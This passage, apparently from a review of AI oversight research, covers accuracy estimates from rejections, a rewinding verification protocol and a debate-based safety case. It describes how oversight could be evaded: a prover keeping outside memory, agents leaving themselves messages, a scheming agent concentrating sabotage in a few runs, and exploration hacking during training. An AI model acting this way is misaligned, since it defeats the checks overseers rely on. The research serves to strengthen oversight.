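With four options and *q* at 95%, the estimate is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. On average, the estimate equals the true accuracy. Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on its likely error. With four options, about 6,600 rejections are enough to put the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence, and about 166,000 are enough to put it within one point.

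That limit is simple and cautious, and the estimate is usually closer. Another of their formulas, 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*, gives the number of rejections that are as informative as one full answer. The number is about 3.2 for a four-option test on which the model is 90% accurate and 71 for a 16-option test on which it is 20% accurate, so the method works best with few options and accurate models.

The proof assumes that the researchers choose specialists at random and that every rejection is correct, but the researchers can ensure only the first. If specialists wrongly reject the right option 5% of the time when it is the one they judge, a perfect model will appear to be about 95% accurate. If the model shares the specialists' misconceptions, the estimate can be too high, because the model gets credit for avoiding an option that was right. The method can't detect either mistake. It also needs questions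 with a fixed set of options, so it can't be used on a research plan unless someone can first break the plan into such questions.

The evidence so far covers only the arithmetic, because Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from existing answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists. On medical abstracts, the estimate from rejections alone was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. In a separate test, a program used such estimates to search for ways of organising AI agents and found designs that beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. No one has yet tested how often real specialists are wrong when they say "not mine", particularly about cases that cross the borders of their fields.

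### Checking a few judgments out of millions

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers a weak verifier's questions to convince it that the output of a long computation is correct. When the prover is an AI model, the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different one. The model has no record of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol on this kind of rewinding.

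The computation can call on human judgment any number of times. One example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. A person could check the result by reading everything, but doing so for every answer would be too expensive.

The protocol applies to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the judgments changes. A prover who defends a false output must therefore have got more than that fraction wrong. If the verifier checks *t* judgments at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε at 30%, 80 checks bring this chance below one in a trillion. The rest of the protocol verifies that the prover combined the judgments correctly.

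This limit is far stronger than any that a run of successful trials could support, because it comes from the structure of the computation rather than the model's record. It applies to each output separately, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. Debate, in contrast, has such guarantees only if one of the debaters is truthful. The protocol also doesn't rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which are coming under more scrutiny as AI improves.

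But robustness is a hard condition to meet. In the obfuscated arguments described earlier, a single wrong step changes the conclusion, so the verifier would have to check nearly every step to be confident of finding the error.

The model must also have no memory outside the state that the verifier restores. Guan and colleagues stress that a prover with external storage could break the guarantee. An agent would have such storage if it found a way to leave itself messages, much as the ExploitGym agents left messages for one another.

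Even when both conditions hold, the proof shows only that the output is the one people's judgments would lead to. If everyone who reads a misleading document believes it, the protocol will certify the wrong conclusion. It also assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, whatever came before, which is only roughly true.

In the first experiment, the judgments came from an image classifier rather than people. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these judgments, and the verifier needed to check only about 80. Compared with the full calculation at the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long. Guan and colleagues had selected images for which the vote was robust. They note that for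 a plain majority vote, the verifier could have sampled some judgments itself, without a prover. The protocol would be more useful for computations that process the judgments further, but nobody has yet shown that the questions people care about can be turned into robust ones.

### Where a safety case needs an error bar

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

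The argument makes four main claims. First, debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played. Second, an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Third, the agent's error rate in use stays at or below a slightly higher limit, ε, because debate training continues. Fourth, an agent with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm, because such harm would take at least *Z* bad actions.

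Sandwiching experiments bear mainly on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, so only systematic error matters, such as a bias that a debater could learn to exploit. They suggest measuring it with trial debates on questions that have known answers. Most of the experiments described in earlier sections report an average error that mixes the two kinds, so even a tight interval around that average wouldn't show how large the systematic error is. According to the sketch, results from mathematics also may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, judges may have unknown biases, and nobody knows how small the systematic error has to be.

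The fourth claim can depend heavily on the size of ε. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad and they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. If 3% are bad, the chance is slightly above 50%. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1%, while 100 support only 3%, so running another 200 trials can change the conclusion.

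But a scheming agent wouldn't spread its bad actions evenly. Over 100 runs, an average of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 33 runs. The developers therefore need to limit the number of bad actions in any one run. In the sketch, debates evaluate every action and the agent is retrained frequently. These steps are meant to enforce the limit, but retraining can correct only what the debates catch.

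The sketch also requires the finished paper to go through several debates and pass them all before anyone uses it. As with overseers in a chain, repetition adds little protection if the debates all miss the same errors.

Some of the other claims have no number to put an error bar on. In exploration hacking, an agent avoids certain winning strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. The first claim requires ruling this out, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. They also list no evidence for the stability assumption, which is that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate don't change its outcome. Rewinding requires a similar robustness, so two rather different protocols both depend on answers that small errors don't change. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques".

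The sketch covers only uses in which a few errors do little harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases often justify a system that is already built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. On that view, a limit on the error rate would need a plan for what to do when the tasks, the people or the model change, since any of these changes can make the old limit meaningless.

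The following table separates the quantities that researchers can already bound from those they can't.

| Quantity | Is there a bound? | What the bound requires, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the tested kinds of people and models on the tested kinds of task | Yes | Enough independent questions and people, and labels of known accuracy |
| Rate of a failure that never occurred in *n* independent trials | Yes, about 3/*n* | The same conditions in use as in the trials |
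| Average loss caused by an agent under adjustable caution | Yes | A harmless fallback, and losses that come to light |
| Chance of accepting a false output from a robust computation | Yes, as small as the verifier wants | A prover without outside memory, and sound judgments |
| Success at capability gaps larger than any tested | No | The fitted lines may bend beyond the tested range |
| Error rate after a system has adapted to its overseer | No | The measured rate is an average over answers the system may no longer give |
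| Rate of catastrophic errors too rare to appear in tests | No useful one | The trials are too few, and people can't learn the rate by letting catastrophes happen |
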